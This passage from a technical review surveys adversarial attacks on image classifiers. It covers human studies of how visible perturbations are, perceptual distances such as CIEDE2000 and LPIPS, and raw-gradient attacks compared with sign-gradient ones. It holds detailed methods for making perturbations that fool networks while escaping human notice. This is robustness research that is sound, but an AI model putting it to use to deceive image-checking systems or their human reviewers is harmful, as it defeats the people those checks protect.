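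The two studies agree better than their correlations suggest. Fezza and colleagues' images all contained perturbations that follow a network's gradients, mostly at very different strengths, and L2 size separates faint noise from heavy noise well. Sen and colleagues compared very different patterns, each at the strength where it just became visible. FGV perturbations also differ in pattern from FGSM perturbations, being concentrated rather than spread evenly, so their smaller L2 size does not guarantee that they are less visible.

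### Small but concentrated changes

In *Security of Facial Forensics Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2019), a raw-gradient attack on networks that detect manipulated faces did poorly with human observers. The attack made a separate perturbation for each image by taking repeated steps along the gradient, with a limit on each pixel's change. The researchers left out the sign function because they considered the gradient's magnitude informative, which is also the reasoning behind FGV.

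They compared these images with images altered by random noise and images altered by a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools the network on most images. In a web survey, 775 people gave 39,680 ratings to pairs of clean and altered images, with 5 meaning the least degradation. Some pairs showed the same clean image twice, as a baseline.

| Images | Root-mean-square change | Average rating |
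|---|---|---|
| Raw-gradient perturbation | 1.27 to 1.50 | 3.45 |
| Universal perturbation | 2.05 to 2.16 | 4.21 |
| Random noise | 2.17 | 4.39 |
| Identical pair | 0 | 4.49 |

The raw-gradient perturbations were about 30% to 40% smaller than the random noise in L2 norm, but they lowered the rating from the baseline by about ten times as much. Huang, Fang and colleagues attribute this to local, condensed distortions and recommend that future attacks on single images keep their changes locally smooth.

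This is a reason for caution about FGV, whose main feature is that it also concentrates its changes. But the study doesn't settle how FGV compares with FGSM, because it included no sign-based perturbations made for single images. The results may also be specific to faces, where people quickly notice small blemishes, and to these networks, whose gradients may highlight different parts of an image than an ordinary photograph classifier's would.

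DeepFool also follows raw gradients, but many of its images in Fezza and colleagues' study looked unchanged. Concentrating a perturbation can make it more visible at a given L2 size, but a small enough perturbation is invisible whether it is concentrated or spread out.

### Comparisons at equal success

A fair test of which method is less visible shows observers images that fool networks equally often. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, compared FGSM in this way with two variants that use models of human vision. One variant makes larger changes where texture hides them, and the other perturbs the image's frequency components according to how well people see them. The researchers made all the images using Inception v3 and adjusted the step sizes so that the images fooled six other networks at similar average rates.

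Ten volunteers rated the distortion in 50 altered images from each method. They saw each image with its original for two seconds and scored it from 1 (very disturbing) to 5 (almost imperceptible).

| Method | Average success on six networks | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.8% | 1.79 |
| Texture and brightness variant | 27.8% | 2.88 |
| Frequency variant | 29.8% | 3.79 |

The same two changes also raised the ratings of two repeated attacks, from 2.12 to 3.17 and 3.80 for one, and from 2.15 to 3.15 and 3.58 for the other. Only ten volunteers rated the images, but the differences are large and consistent. They show that an attacker can make FGSM's noise much less disturbing while fooling at least as many networks on average, although the frequency variant was weaker than FGSM on ordinary networks and stronger on adversarially trained ones.

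The frequency variant uses the gradient's magnitudes, while FGSM and the texture variant use only its signs, so comparing them comes close to testing the effect of the sign function. But the frequency variant also works on frequencies instead of pixels and weights them by visibility, so Wang and colleagues' results can't show how much of the improvement comes from dropping the sign.

None of these studies tested observers on FGV and FGSM images with equal success rates, so the evidence that FGV's perturbations are less visible rests on their PASS scores and smaller L2 size. Fezza and colleagues' results give some support to both measures for gradient-based noise, but the face study shows that a raw-gradient perturbation can look worse than a larger, more evenly spread one.

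### Spotting a change without the original

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people recruited online to judge whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. Each participant judged 50 images, consisting of the original and four perturbed versions of ten photographs, with L-infinity limits of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 on the perturbations.

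| L-infinity limit | How often people recognised the perturbation |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | Almost never |
| 2/255 | Poorly |
| 4/255 | More than half the time |
| 8/255 | Over 80% of the time |

The paper gives the exact rates only in a chart, which also shows how often people wrongly flagged the originals. Those false alarms matter because someone who called every image perturbed would detect 100% of the perturbed ones.

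The survey probably overstates how often people would notice such images in everyday use. Participants knew that many of the images were perturbed, and the instructions included examples at 8/255 and 1/255. The 50 images also included the original of each bird, which gave participants something to compare against.

Redgrave and Czajka argue that attacks with low perturbation limits are more dangerous because a human operator would miss them, while perturbations of 8/255 may be too visible for an attack to succeed. This argument applies only when a person checks the images. In a system that processes images automatically, an obvious perturbation does as much harm as an invisible one.

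The survey also suggests that recent progress in minimum-norm attacks makes little difference to how images look. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing every value in these photographs by 1/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 size of about 1.5. The median sizes on an ordinary ResNet-50 are much smaller, at 0.31 for DeepFool and 0.09 for SuperDeepFool. If people almost never notice the 1/255 change, they are unlikely to see a difference between the two attacks, unless one of them concentrates its changes in a few pixels.

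### SCOOTER

Many newer attacks change colours or regenerate parts of the picture, with no limit on pixel norms. Their designers often claim that people won't notice. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) introduces a standard procedure for testing such claims and applies it to six of these unrestricted attacks, with results from 346 participants.

Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the altered image in at least five of six pairs. They then rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They also saw six images that tested whether they were paying attention. Three were photographs so badly corrupted that they should be obvious as modified, and three contained written instructions to choose a particular answer. Participants who failed two of these six checks were excluded.

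A user study that is too small may miss a difference between real and altered images. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test instead of the typical test for a difference. An attack passes only if the data show that the average ratings of real and altered images differ by less than 0.2.

| Attack | What it changes | Success on the network | Altered images | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
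| SemanticAdv | Hue and saturation of the whole image | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Colours of some regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colours of image segments | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Mainly background edges and textures | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Edges and background details | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | The whole image, which it regenerates | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

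All six attacks failed the equivalence test. Even for AdvPP, the least visible, ratings of real and altered images differed by 1.11 points, more than five times the permitted 0.2. AdvPP and ACA also made participants less confident about the real photographs, which they rated lower than participants in the other four experiments did.

The target was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which probably took larger changes to fool than an ordinary network would. This may explain why cAdv did better in an earlier study. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), which introduced cAdv, people preferred its images over the originals 47.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the two apart. A stronger version still reached 43.7%. But for a repeated version of FGSM, the figure fell from 49.7% to 33.2% when the average largest change rose to about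 a third of the brightness range. A large L-infinity norm therefore put people off much less when the change was in colour than when it was noise.

Fazlija and colleagues also tested whether 15 scores that compare an image with its original could predict the ratings of individual images. Even the best, a neural network score called TOPIQ, rarely had a rank correlation with the ratings above 0.3 within an attack, and for three attacks the correlation was close to zero. Fezza and colleagues found correlations of 0.9 and more, but the images from a single SCOOTER attack vary less in strength than theirs, and SCOOTER's raters, unlike theirs, never saw the originals that the scores use for comparison. A score can correctly register that a wall has changed from blue to green, while a rater who sees only the green wall notices nothing odd.

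### Naming the object

People can usually name an object despite obvious noise, but a small perturbation norm doesn't guarantee that they can. For *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) recruited 399 people for three online studies, one each for L0, L2 and L-infinity. The studies used small images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and participants chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images.

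Each study had three groups, so that nobody could recognise an altered image from having seen its original. The first group saw unaltered images, and the second saw ordinary adversarial images. The third saw images that the researchers had altered to mislead people as well as the network, while keeping the norm small.

In the L0 study, changing about 4% of a digit's pixels, or roughly 31 of 784, reduced the third group's accuracy to 3%. Random guessing among ten digits would give 10%, so the participants saw different digits rather than merely being confused by the altered ones. Sharif and colleagues stress that this shows what the usual limits allow, and that a particular attack within them may still produce images that look unchanged.

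They also describe the opposite case, where the change has a large norm but the object is still easy to name. A slight shift or rotation would have little effect on PASS, but it can change nearly every value in a small photograph, some by 87% of the brightness range or more.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) examines changes to an image that alter the label people give it but not the label a network gives it. The study altered MNIST digits within L-infinity limits of 0.3 and 0.4 and kept the images that people labeled as a different digit. Networks trained to resist perturbations tended to agree with people on these images less often than other networks did. Such training teaches a network to keep its label for any change within the limit, even one that turns the digit into another.

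## Distances and constraints that hide a perturbation

An L2 norm gives a change of 5 steps the same weight in a clear sky as in a patch of grass, but people see it more easily in the sky. They are also less sensitive to changes in some colours and to very fine patterns. Some attacks therefore cap the change at each pixel according to its surroundings. Others replace the norm in their objective with a distance that gives less weight to changes people tend to miss.

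### Limits that follow the texture

Texture masks noise because the visual system responds to contrast relative to the contrast nearby.

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) describes CornerSearch, an attack that changes as few pixels as possible. CornerSearch tries extreme values at every pixel, ranks the results by how far they close the logit gap, and tests random combinations of the best ones. On CIFAR-10 it needed a median of only 2 pixels out of 1,024. The changed pixels are easy to spot because they usually have a completely different colour from their neighbours. If every pixel in the image has the same limit on how much it can change, that limit has to be very small to hide changes in a clear sky.

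Croce and Hein therefore give each pixel its own limit. For a greyscale image with values from 0 to 1, the limit on the change δᵢ to pixel i is

|δᵢ| ≤ κ · σᵢ, where σᵢ = √min(rᵢ, cᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the standard deviation of the pixel's value and the values of its left and right neighbours, and cᵢ uses the neighbours above and below instead. The constant κ sets the overall strength, and the table uses 0.8, the paper's value for MNIST.

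| Pixel | Values along the row | Values along the column | σᵢ | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a plain wall | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| In fur | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.23 (58 steps) |
| On the edge of a door | 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The wall pixel can't change at all, while the fur pixel can change by almost a quarter of the brightness range. The door pixel shows why the formula takes the smaller of the two deviations. Its row varies strongly, but a changed pixel would still stand out as a break in a straight vertical line. The formula doesn't protect diagonal edges in this way because they vary in both directions.

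For colour images, the attack multiplies each of a pixel's three colour values by 1 + λσ, where λ is between −κ and κ and each colour has its own σ. The pixel gets lighter or darker, but its colour stays roughly the same.

The square root makes the limits loose in areas that are almost plain. If the smaller deviation is 0.01, or about 2.5 steps, σ is 0.1 and the greyscale limit is 0.08, or 20 steps. This is far above the 3 steps that the *GreedyFool* formula gives as noticeable over mid-grey. The colour rule is stricter and allows a change of about 5 steps for a mid-grey pixel in the same area, with the κ of 0.4 that Croce and Hein use for CIFAR-10.

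The limits also weaken the attack. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, changing at most 10 pixels without them left 2.2% of images correctly classified. With the local limits, CornerSearch left 52.4% even when it could change 100 pixels, and a version of PGD left 27.6%. To support the claim that the changes are imperceptible, Croce and Hein show example images and magnified details, but no test with observers.

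### Colour differences

The three colour values of a pixel contribute unequally to its brightness. In the standard formula for displays, green light accounts for about 72% of luminance, red for 21% and blue for 7%. A norm computed on the three values weights them equally.

The CIELAB colour space describes a colour by its lightness and two coordinates, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. Its designers chose the coordinates so that equal distances would look about equally different. CIEDE2000 is a later formula that corrects the remaining errors:

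ΔE = √[(ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R · (ΔC/S_C) · (ΔH/S_H)]

ΔL, ΔC and ΔH are the differences in lightness, chroma (roughly, how vivid the colour is) and hue. The divisors and the factor R depend on the two colours. For example, S_C is 1 + 0.045C, where C is their average chroma, so when C is 40, a chroma difference of 2.8 counts as 1. The divisor grows with chroma because people notice chroma differences less in vivid colours.

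Rony and colleagues, whose ALMA attack can minimise this distance, give a rough scale. A ΔE below 1 is imperceptible, 1 to 2 is visible on close examination, and 2 to 10 is visible at a glance. Above 10, people see two different colours.

CIEDE2000's corrections make the distance harder to minimise. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) points out that CIEDE2000 involves complicated nonconvex operations and does not equal an Lp distance in any colour space. It uses the simpler CIELAB distance to save computation.

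*Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) introduces two attacks that use perceptual colour distance. The first, PerC-C&W, replaces the L2 size of the perturbation in the Carlini–Wagner objective with the square root of the sum of squared ΔE values (perceptual colour differences) over all pixels. The second, PerC-AL, avoids the penalty constant by alternating between steps that promote misclassification and steps that reduce the colour distance.

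In the supplement to the 2020 conference version, Zhao and colleagues compare PerC-C&W with other attacks. Every attack in the table succeeded on every image. The L2 column uses pixel values from 0 to 1, and the largest change is given in 8-bit steps.

| Attack | Maximum steps | L2 | Largest change | Colour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 9,000 | 0.41 | 3.74 | 54.17 |
| PerC-C&W | 1,000 | 0.90 | 6.71 | 51.35 |
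| PerC-C&W | 9,000 | 0.56 | 6.58 | 33.00 |
| DDN | 100 | 0.35 | 4.03 | 49.43 |

With 9,000 steps, PerC-C&W's perturbations have a 37% larger L2 size and a 76% larger maximum change than Carlini–Wagner's, but a 39% smaller colour distance. The attack needs many steps to gain this advantage. After 1,000 steps, its colour distance is still slightly larger than DDN's after 100, although DDN does not account for colour.

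PerC-C&W also optimises for a lower colour distance, so the table doesn't show that people see less distortion. If the change were spread evenly over a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, a colour distance of 54.17 would mean a ΔE of about 0.18 per pixel, and 33.00 would mean about 0.11. Both are far below 1, so people could see a difference between the attacks only where the changes are concentrated. CIEDE2000 doesn't measure visibility well there either, because it compares one pixel at a time and gives a colour change the same weight on a wall as in grass.

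### Fine patterns

People are most sensitive to patterns with a spatial frequency of a few light–dark cycles per degree of the visual field, and their sensitivity falls steeply for finer patterns. An attacker can therefore hide a perturbation by keeping it to high spatial frequencies.

*Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) introduces SSAH, an attack that hides its perturbation with a low-frequency constraint. SSAH changes the image so that the network's internal features no longer resemble those of the original. The constraint discourages changes to the image's smooth, low-frequency part.

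In two neighbouring pixels, for example, the average is the low-frequency part and the difference is the high-frequency part. Raising both pixels by 6 steps raises the average by 6, while raising one by 6 and lowering the other by 6 leaves the average unchanged. The two perturbations have the same size under every Lp norm, but only the first has a low-frequency part.

The paper compares SSAH with Carlini–Wagner and PerC-AL on ImageNet:

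| Attack | Steps | Success | Low-frequency change | Colour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 1,000 | 99.27% | 0.67 | 152.51 |
| PerC-AL | 1,000 | 98.78% | 1.59 | 90.62 |
| SSAH | 200 | 98.01% | 0.06 | 124.32 |

PerC-AL and SSAH each score lowest on the measure they are designed to reduce. PerC-AL changes the low frequencies more than twice as much as Carlini–Wagner, so a smaller colour distance can come with a larger change of another kind. Comparing SSAH with Carlini–Wagner on colour distance is fairer, because neither attack minimises it. SSAH's colour distance is 18% smaller, but its success rate is slightly lower.

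The spatial frequency that reaches the eye depends on the viewing distance and the size of the display, so a constraint on the image file can't determine it. If one degree of the visual field covers 60 pixels, a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel has 30 cycles per degree, near the limit of normal eyesight. Enlarging the picture six times reduces this to 5 cycles per degree, where people are far more sensitive. Someone who zooms in may therefore see noise that was invisible at normal size.

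### LPIPS and DISTS

Formulas for texture, colour or frequency each cover one aspect of vision. LPIPS, a distance from 2018, instead uses the internal features of a neural network trained to classify images. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compute it as follows:

1. Run both images through the network and record the activations (the outputs) of several layers.
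2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of activations to an L2 length of 1.
3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join all the values into one vector φ(x) for each image.

The distance is then

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Suppose a position has activations of 3 and 4, which scale to 0.6 and 0.8. If the perturbation changes them to 4 and 3, they scale to 0.8 and 0.6, and the position contributes √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28 before step 3. The position contributes nothing if the perturbation doubles them to 6 and 8, because they still scale to 0.6 and 0.8.

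The original LPIPS also weights the features to fit human judgements of similarity. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out these weights because the distance matched human vision well without them in earlier tests.

DISTS, a related distance from 2020, compares the feature maps of two images much as SSIM compares the images themselves. It compares the maps' average values, which capture texture, and their correlation, which captures structure. Replacing one patch of grass with another therefore produces a smaller distance under DISTS than under a measure that compares the patches position by position.

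### Attacks within an LPIPS limit

Laidlaw and colleagues built two fixed-budget attacks that limit LPIPS instead of a norm. Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) follows the pattern of PGD. For each step, it approximates the change in features by Jδ, where the matrix J describes how fast each feature changes with each pixel. If g is the gradient of the loss and η the permitted distance, the best step is

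δ = η · (JᵀJ)⁻¹g / √(gᵀ(JᵀJ)⁻¹g)

If the features were the pixel values, J would be the identity matrix and the step would be η · g/‖g‖₂, the raw-gradient step used in FGV. PPGD adjusts that step for how strongly each pixel affects the distance. Finding the inverse directly would take too much computation, so PPGD approximates the step with an iterative solver.

The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) uses a penalty, as Carlini and Wagner did. It maximises

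(highest wrong logit − correct logit) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is zero when the LPIPS distance is within the limit ε and proportional to the excess when it is not. The attack adjusts λ to find an image within the limit.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested whether LPIPS predicts what people notice. Online participants saw two images for one second each, with a quarter-second blank screen between them, and said whether they were the same or different. The study collected about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 pairs. The altered images came from PPGD, LPA and five other attacks, including L2, L-infinity, spatial and recolouring attacks, each at three strengths. Participants answered "different" for only 4.1% of identical pairs.

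For each attack and strength, the researchers compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of pairs that people called different. With AlexNet as the feature network, the correlation was 0.94. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS correlated with the human answers better than L2 did. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual images, so 0.94 overstates how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice a particular perturbation.

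The researchers also used the study to choose limits at which the attacks were about equally noticeable. The table shows accuracy at the medium limits on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet.

| Training of the network | L-infinity attack | L2 attack | PPGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against L-infinity attacks | 55.7% | 3.7% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Against L2 attacks | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.0% | 0.5% |
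| Against LPIPS-limited attacks | 45.0% | 37.7% | 29.2% | 2.4% |

The L2 attack left 41.0% of images correctly classified on the network trained against L2 attacks, while LPA left 0.5%. An attacker who can change the image until people start to notice can therefore cause many more errors by limiting LPIPS than by limiting L2.

Training a network against LPIPS-limited attacks helped more against other attacks than against LPA itself. That network classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five other attacks, compared with 12.3% for the network trained against L2 attacks.

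### How an optimiser exploits a learned distance

LPIPS approximates human vision, so an optimiser that raises the loss while keeping the LPIPS distance small can produce changes that people miss, but also visible changes that barely affect the network's features. This can happen even if LPIPS agrees with human judgements on ordinary distortions, because the optimiser may find changes that don't occur in the images used to test LPIPS.

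The PPGD formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a two-pixel image has a loss gradient of (1, 1). The features change by 2 for each unit of change in the first pixel and by 0.5 for each unit in the second, while people notice changes to both pixels equally. The table compares two steps with a measured distance of 1.

| Step | Changes to the two pixels | Rise in loss | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
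| Along the gradient | 0.49, 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| PPGD | 0.12, 1.94 | 2.06 | 1.94 |

PPGD changes the second pixel 16 times as much as the first because the distance gives too little weight to changes in the second pixel. At the same measured distance, the loss rises more than twice as much, but the visible change is 2.8 times as large. A simple L2 limit would have prevented this.

The LPIPS distance also depends on which network supplies the features. Laidlaw and colleagues call an attack self-bounded if that network is the classifier under attack, and externally bounded if it is a different one. With an external network, the optimiser can search for changes that affect the classifier but not the network used to measure the distance. A self-bounded distance can instead overstate how visible a faint perturbation is, as the Inception v3 distance did for PGD images in Sen and colleagues'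 study.

Laidlaw and colleagues' study is somewhat reassuring because its images included those from PPGD and LPA, attacks that optimise against LPIPS. If LPIPS had disagreed badly with human judgements on these images, the correlation would probably have been lower than 0.94. This result supports LPIPS only for the limits and viewing times in the study. It is safer to test a new attack with human observers or a distance that the attack did not optimise.

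To keep the image realistic, diffusion-based attacks use a model that has learned to produce pictures by removing noise step by step. The attacker changes the model's internal representation of a photograph so that the alterations look like plausible textures or objects instead of noise. DiffAttack and ACA work this way, but both failed the SCOOTER test, so their changes were not imperceptible.

### Capping the largest changes

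Local limits and perceptual distances both affect how concentrated a perturbation is. FGV concentrates its changes on the pixels with the largest gradients. L1 attacks concentrate them much more, because one change of 100 steps adds as much to the L1 norm as 100 changes of 1 step.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much less often L1 attacks succeed when no single value may change by more than a cap c. They kept the limit on L1 size and added the cap to three attacks: an L1 version of APGD, a sparse attack called SLIDE, and FMN. After each update, each attack moves the perturbation to the closest one that satisfies the cap, the L1 limit and the valid pixel range.

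To measure how widely a perturbation is spread, they use its effective support:

‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂²

If k values change by equal amounts and the rest stay the same, the effective support is k. If the changes are uneven, it is smaller than k. For example, changes of 6, 2, 1 and 1 have an effective support of 100/42, or about 2.4.

The tests covered 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary network. For each, the researchers chose the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success, and all of these caps were 32/255 or lower. The median combination kept 97% of its success, while the largest change fell by 80% and the effective support nearly tripled.

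The attacks must apply the cap during the search. On CIFAR-10, clipping finished perturbations to 16/255 left APGD with a success rate of 47% and FMN with 4%. When the attacks applied the same cap at every step, both succeeded on about 92% of images, because they could make up for the limit on some pixels by changing others more.

A capped perturbation might look less concentrated only because it is smaller. To check this, Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attacks with the same total L1 size as the capped ones for each image. For APGD on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the median largest change was 117 steps without the cap and 4 with it, and the effective support was 215 values without the cap and 1,770 with it. The capped attack therefore spread the same total change over more values.

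They also measured LPIPS and DISTS on the ResNet-50:

| Attack and cap | Success, uncapped → capped | LPIPS, uncapped → capped | DISTS, uncapped → capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, 4/255 | 89.4% → 85.5% | 0.0155 → 0.0049 | 0.0194 → 0.0074 |
| SLIDE, 8/255 | 86.6% → 83.7% | 0.0098 → 0.0073 | 0.0126 → 0.0104 |
| FMN, 8/255 | 90.1% → 88.6% | 0.0041 → 0.0025 | 0.0065 → 0.0044 |

With the cap, LPIPS and DISTS distances fell for all three attacks, even when the comparison included only images on which the attack succeeded both with and without it. None of the attacks optimises either distance, so these falls are better evidence of less visible distortion than a fall in a distance that an attack minimises. However, FMN without the cap already had lower distances than APGD with it. Searching for the smallest perturbation therefore reduced measured distortion more than capping an attack that tries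 to do the most damage within its limit.

Shirian and colleagues tested no human observers and caution that the lower distances don't establish that people can't see the changes.

The cap reduced the attack's success more on some adversarially trained networks. On two transformer networks trained against L-infinity attacks, APGD's success fell by more than 5% at every cap tested, even 64/255. This may be because such training makes a network resistant to small changes spread over many pixels, so an L1 attack has to rely on a few large ones.

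### Steering the change towards sensitive pixels

Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, made perturbations more concentrated instead. Their attack computes the gradient of the correct class's logit once, on the original image, and turns its magnitudes into an importance map M with an average of 1. It then adds a reward to the loss that is approximately proportional to

Σ (Mᵢ − 1) · |δᵢ|

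Changing a location with importance 3 gives a reward of 2 per unit of change, while changing one with importance 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.5 per unit. As in FGV, the gradient's magnitudes direct more of the change to sensitive pixels, but here they only influence the search and don't determine the perturbation's direction.

The researchers attacked ten adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They limited the average change to 4 steps and the change at each location to around 12. Under the same limits, the guided attack's success rate was 2.52 to 17.70 percentage points higher than the best rate among PMA and two versions of APGD.

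Part of the gain came from spreading the change unevenly, regardless of the pattern. On one ImageNet network, the attack's success rate was 24.0% without a map, 29.2% with a randomly shuffled map, and 36.8% with the real one. In a separate test on that architecture under the same limits, an L1 version of APGD succeeded 69.0% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the guided attack.

Shirian and Vadaei measured visibility only with image similarity scores. The table gives averages over the four ImageNet networks. Lower LPIPS and DISTS scores and higher SSIM scores mean the altered image is closer to the original.

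| Attack | Largest change in steps | LPIPS | DISTS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 13.3 | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0.947 |
| APGD, logit margin | 13.7 | 0.042 | 0.084 | 0.946 |
| PMA | 11.5 | 0.042 | 0.082 | 0.950 |
| Guided attack | 16.9 | 0.051 | 0.103 | 0.937 |

The guided attack is worse on all three scores, and also worse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Shirian and Vadaei therefore claim an improvement in attack success, not in visual quality.

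In both studies, more concentrated perturbations had higher LPIPS and DISTS at about the same total L1 size. The studies differ on attack success, partly because their attacks started from opposite extremes. On an ordinary network, the uncapped L1 attacks put most of their change into a few hundred input values, so they could spread it out with little loss of success. The other attacks in *Don't Waste the Noise* spread their changes almost evenly, so they gained from concentrating them. Their total budget was also more than 100 times as large, at about 2,360 for a 224 by 224 photograph with values from 0 to 1, compared with 20 in the cap study.

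FGV is closer to the second situation. If the gradient is Gaussian, FGV's perturbation has an effective support of 2/π of all pixel values, or about 96,000 out of 150,528. The change is spread far more widely than in even the capped L1 perturbations, although rounding and less even gradients would reduce the effective support. But FGV needs a smaller total change than FGSM, while the guided attack uses nearly as much change as its rivals. Whether FGV's images look better depends on whether its smaller total change outweighs its greater concentration, and neither study tests that.

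## What less visible perturbations give up

If the only limit is on how much any pixel can change, a smaller or more concentrated perturbation raises the loss less than a sign step does. It also tends to fool fewer other networks, and saving, compressing or photographing the image can restore the correct label.

### Unused room under a per-pixel limit

Suppose no pixel value may change by more than ε. FGSM changes every value by exactly ε, while a raw-gradient step can change only the value with the largest gradient by that much and changes all the others by less.

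For the gradient (6, 2, 1, 1) and a limit of 0.1 on the change to each value, the longest step along the raw gradient is (0.1, 0.033, 0.017, 0.017). This raw step raises the linearised loss by 0.7, compared with 1 for FGSM, and uses 42% of the total change that the limit allows. The shortfall is larger in a real image, where the largest gradient entry is further above the average. With Gaussian gradients over 150,528 values, the raw step uses about 17% of the allowed change and raises the loss by about 27% as much as FGSM.

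An attacker can take a longer raw step and clip any change that exceeds the limit. As the step gets longer, more changes reach the limit, until the perturbation is the same as FGSM's. The attack gets stronger only as it loses the differences in magnitude that made the raw step less visible.

According to *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Agarwal, Singh and Vatsa (2020) found in their experiments for *The Role of ‘Sign’ and ‘Direction’ of Gradient* that the signed gradient significantly outperformed the raw gradient in a single step, and that the gradient's magnitude alone was not enough for a successful attack. Huang and colleagues' earlier MNIST test favoured the raw gradient, but they compared steps of equal L2 size, and which gradient works better depends on which norm the comparison holds fixed.

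### Raw gradients in repeated steps

PGD repeats the sign step and clips the perturbation to the limit each time. The simplest way to use raw gradients is to replace the sign with the gradient, multiplied by a step size α. This α has to be large because the gradients are small. *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients* (Liu and Tsang, 2020) reports that most gradient entries on MNIST are between 0.00001 and 0.0001, while consecutive pixel values are 1/256 apart.

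Even with a well-chosen α, this version is usually weaker than PGD. *Rethinking PGD Attack* attributes part of the problem to the clipping. Suppose the limit is 8 and the first raw step raises a pixel by 20, which clipping reduces to 8. If the next step lowers the pixel by 5, the change falls to 3, although the two raw steps add up to an increase of 15.

The paper's own attack, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps the unclipped total u and clips only a copy of it to compute the next gradient:

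uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + α · ∇ₓJ(θ, x + clip(uₜ), y)

In the example, u goes from 20 to 15, so the clipped change stays at 8. Because u starts at zero, it equals α times the sum of the gradients so far. The attack clips u one last time so that the finished image stays within the limit.

The table shows the accuracy that each attack left on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 8/255.

| Attack | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 7 steps | Values at the limit after 7 steps |
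|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (sign) | 65.51% | 46.74% | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| Raw gradient, clipped every step | 58.74% | 46.70% | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| RGD | 55.65% | 45.14% | 42.88% | 70.6% |

The clipped raw attack leaves many values near zero, so a single raw step is weaker because it leaves much of the allowance unused. RGD beats PGD with fewer values at the limit, so using the whole allowance isn't the only thing that matters. The raw attacks' lead after one step does not contradict Agarwal and colleagues, because PGD's first step was not a full FGSM step. Only 31.7% of PGD's values had reached the limit by then.

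RGD's advantage is consistent but small. Across 19 combinations of network, dataset and limit, RGD lowered accuracy more than PGD in 17 and by the same amount in two, and the largest difference was 1.15 percentage points. The clipped raw attack did worse than PGD in 15 of the 19, by up to 4.92 points.

More steps shrink the gap between RGD and PGD. Replacing the first two of APGD's 100 steps with RGD steps lowered accuracy by at most another 0.33 points. A tester who can run many steps therefore loses little by using the gradient's sign.

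RGD shows that a strong L-infinity attack doesn't need the sign function, but it does little to make the perturbation less visible. Because 70.6% of the perturbation's values are at the limit, it probably looks much like PGD's.

Liu and Tsang keep the magnitudes in a coarser form. They divide the gradient by its largest entry, multiply by a whole number b and round, except that any entry with magnitude below 1 becomes 1 or −1, depending on its sign. With b = 3, the gradient (6, 2, 1, 1) becomes (3, 1, 1, 1), and with b = 1 it becomes the ordinary sign vector.

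Liu and Tsang exclude zeros because most values would otherwise not change at all. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, their version of PGD lowered the worst accuracy in five runs from 92.56% to 92.17%. This is another small gain, and the attack gets it by changing even unimportant pixels.

### Rescaling the gradient for transfer

In the 2016 tests by Rozsa and colleagues, FGV images transferred less often than FGSM images, but their perturbations were also smaller. Later attacks keep the raw gradient's direction but rescale each step to the size of a sign step, then clip the total perturbation to the usual limit.

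*Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* matches the L2 length. Each step is

α · (‖sign(g)‖₂ / ‖g‖₂) · g

where g is the loss gradient and α is the change that a sign step would make to each value. Zhang, Karjauv and colleagues, in *Is FGSM Optimal or Necessary for L∞ Adversarial Attack?*, instead divide the gradient by its mean absolute value, which matches the average change. The table compares the steps for the gradient (6, 2, 1, 1) and α = 1.

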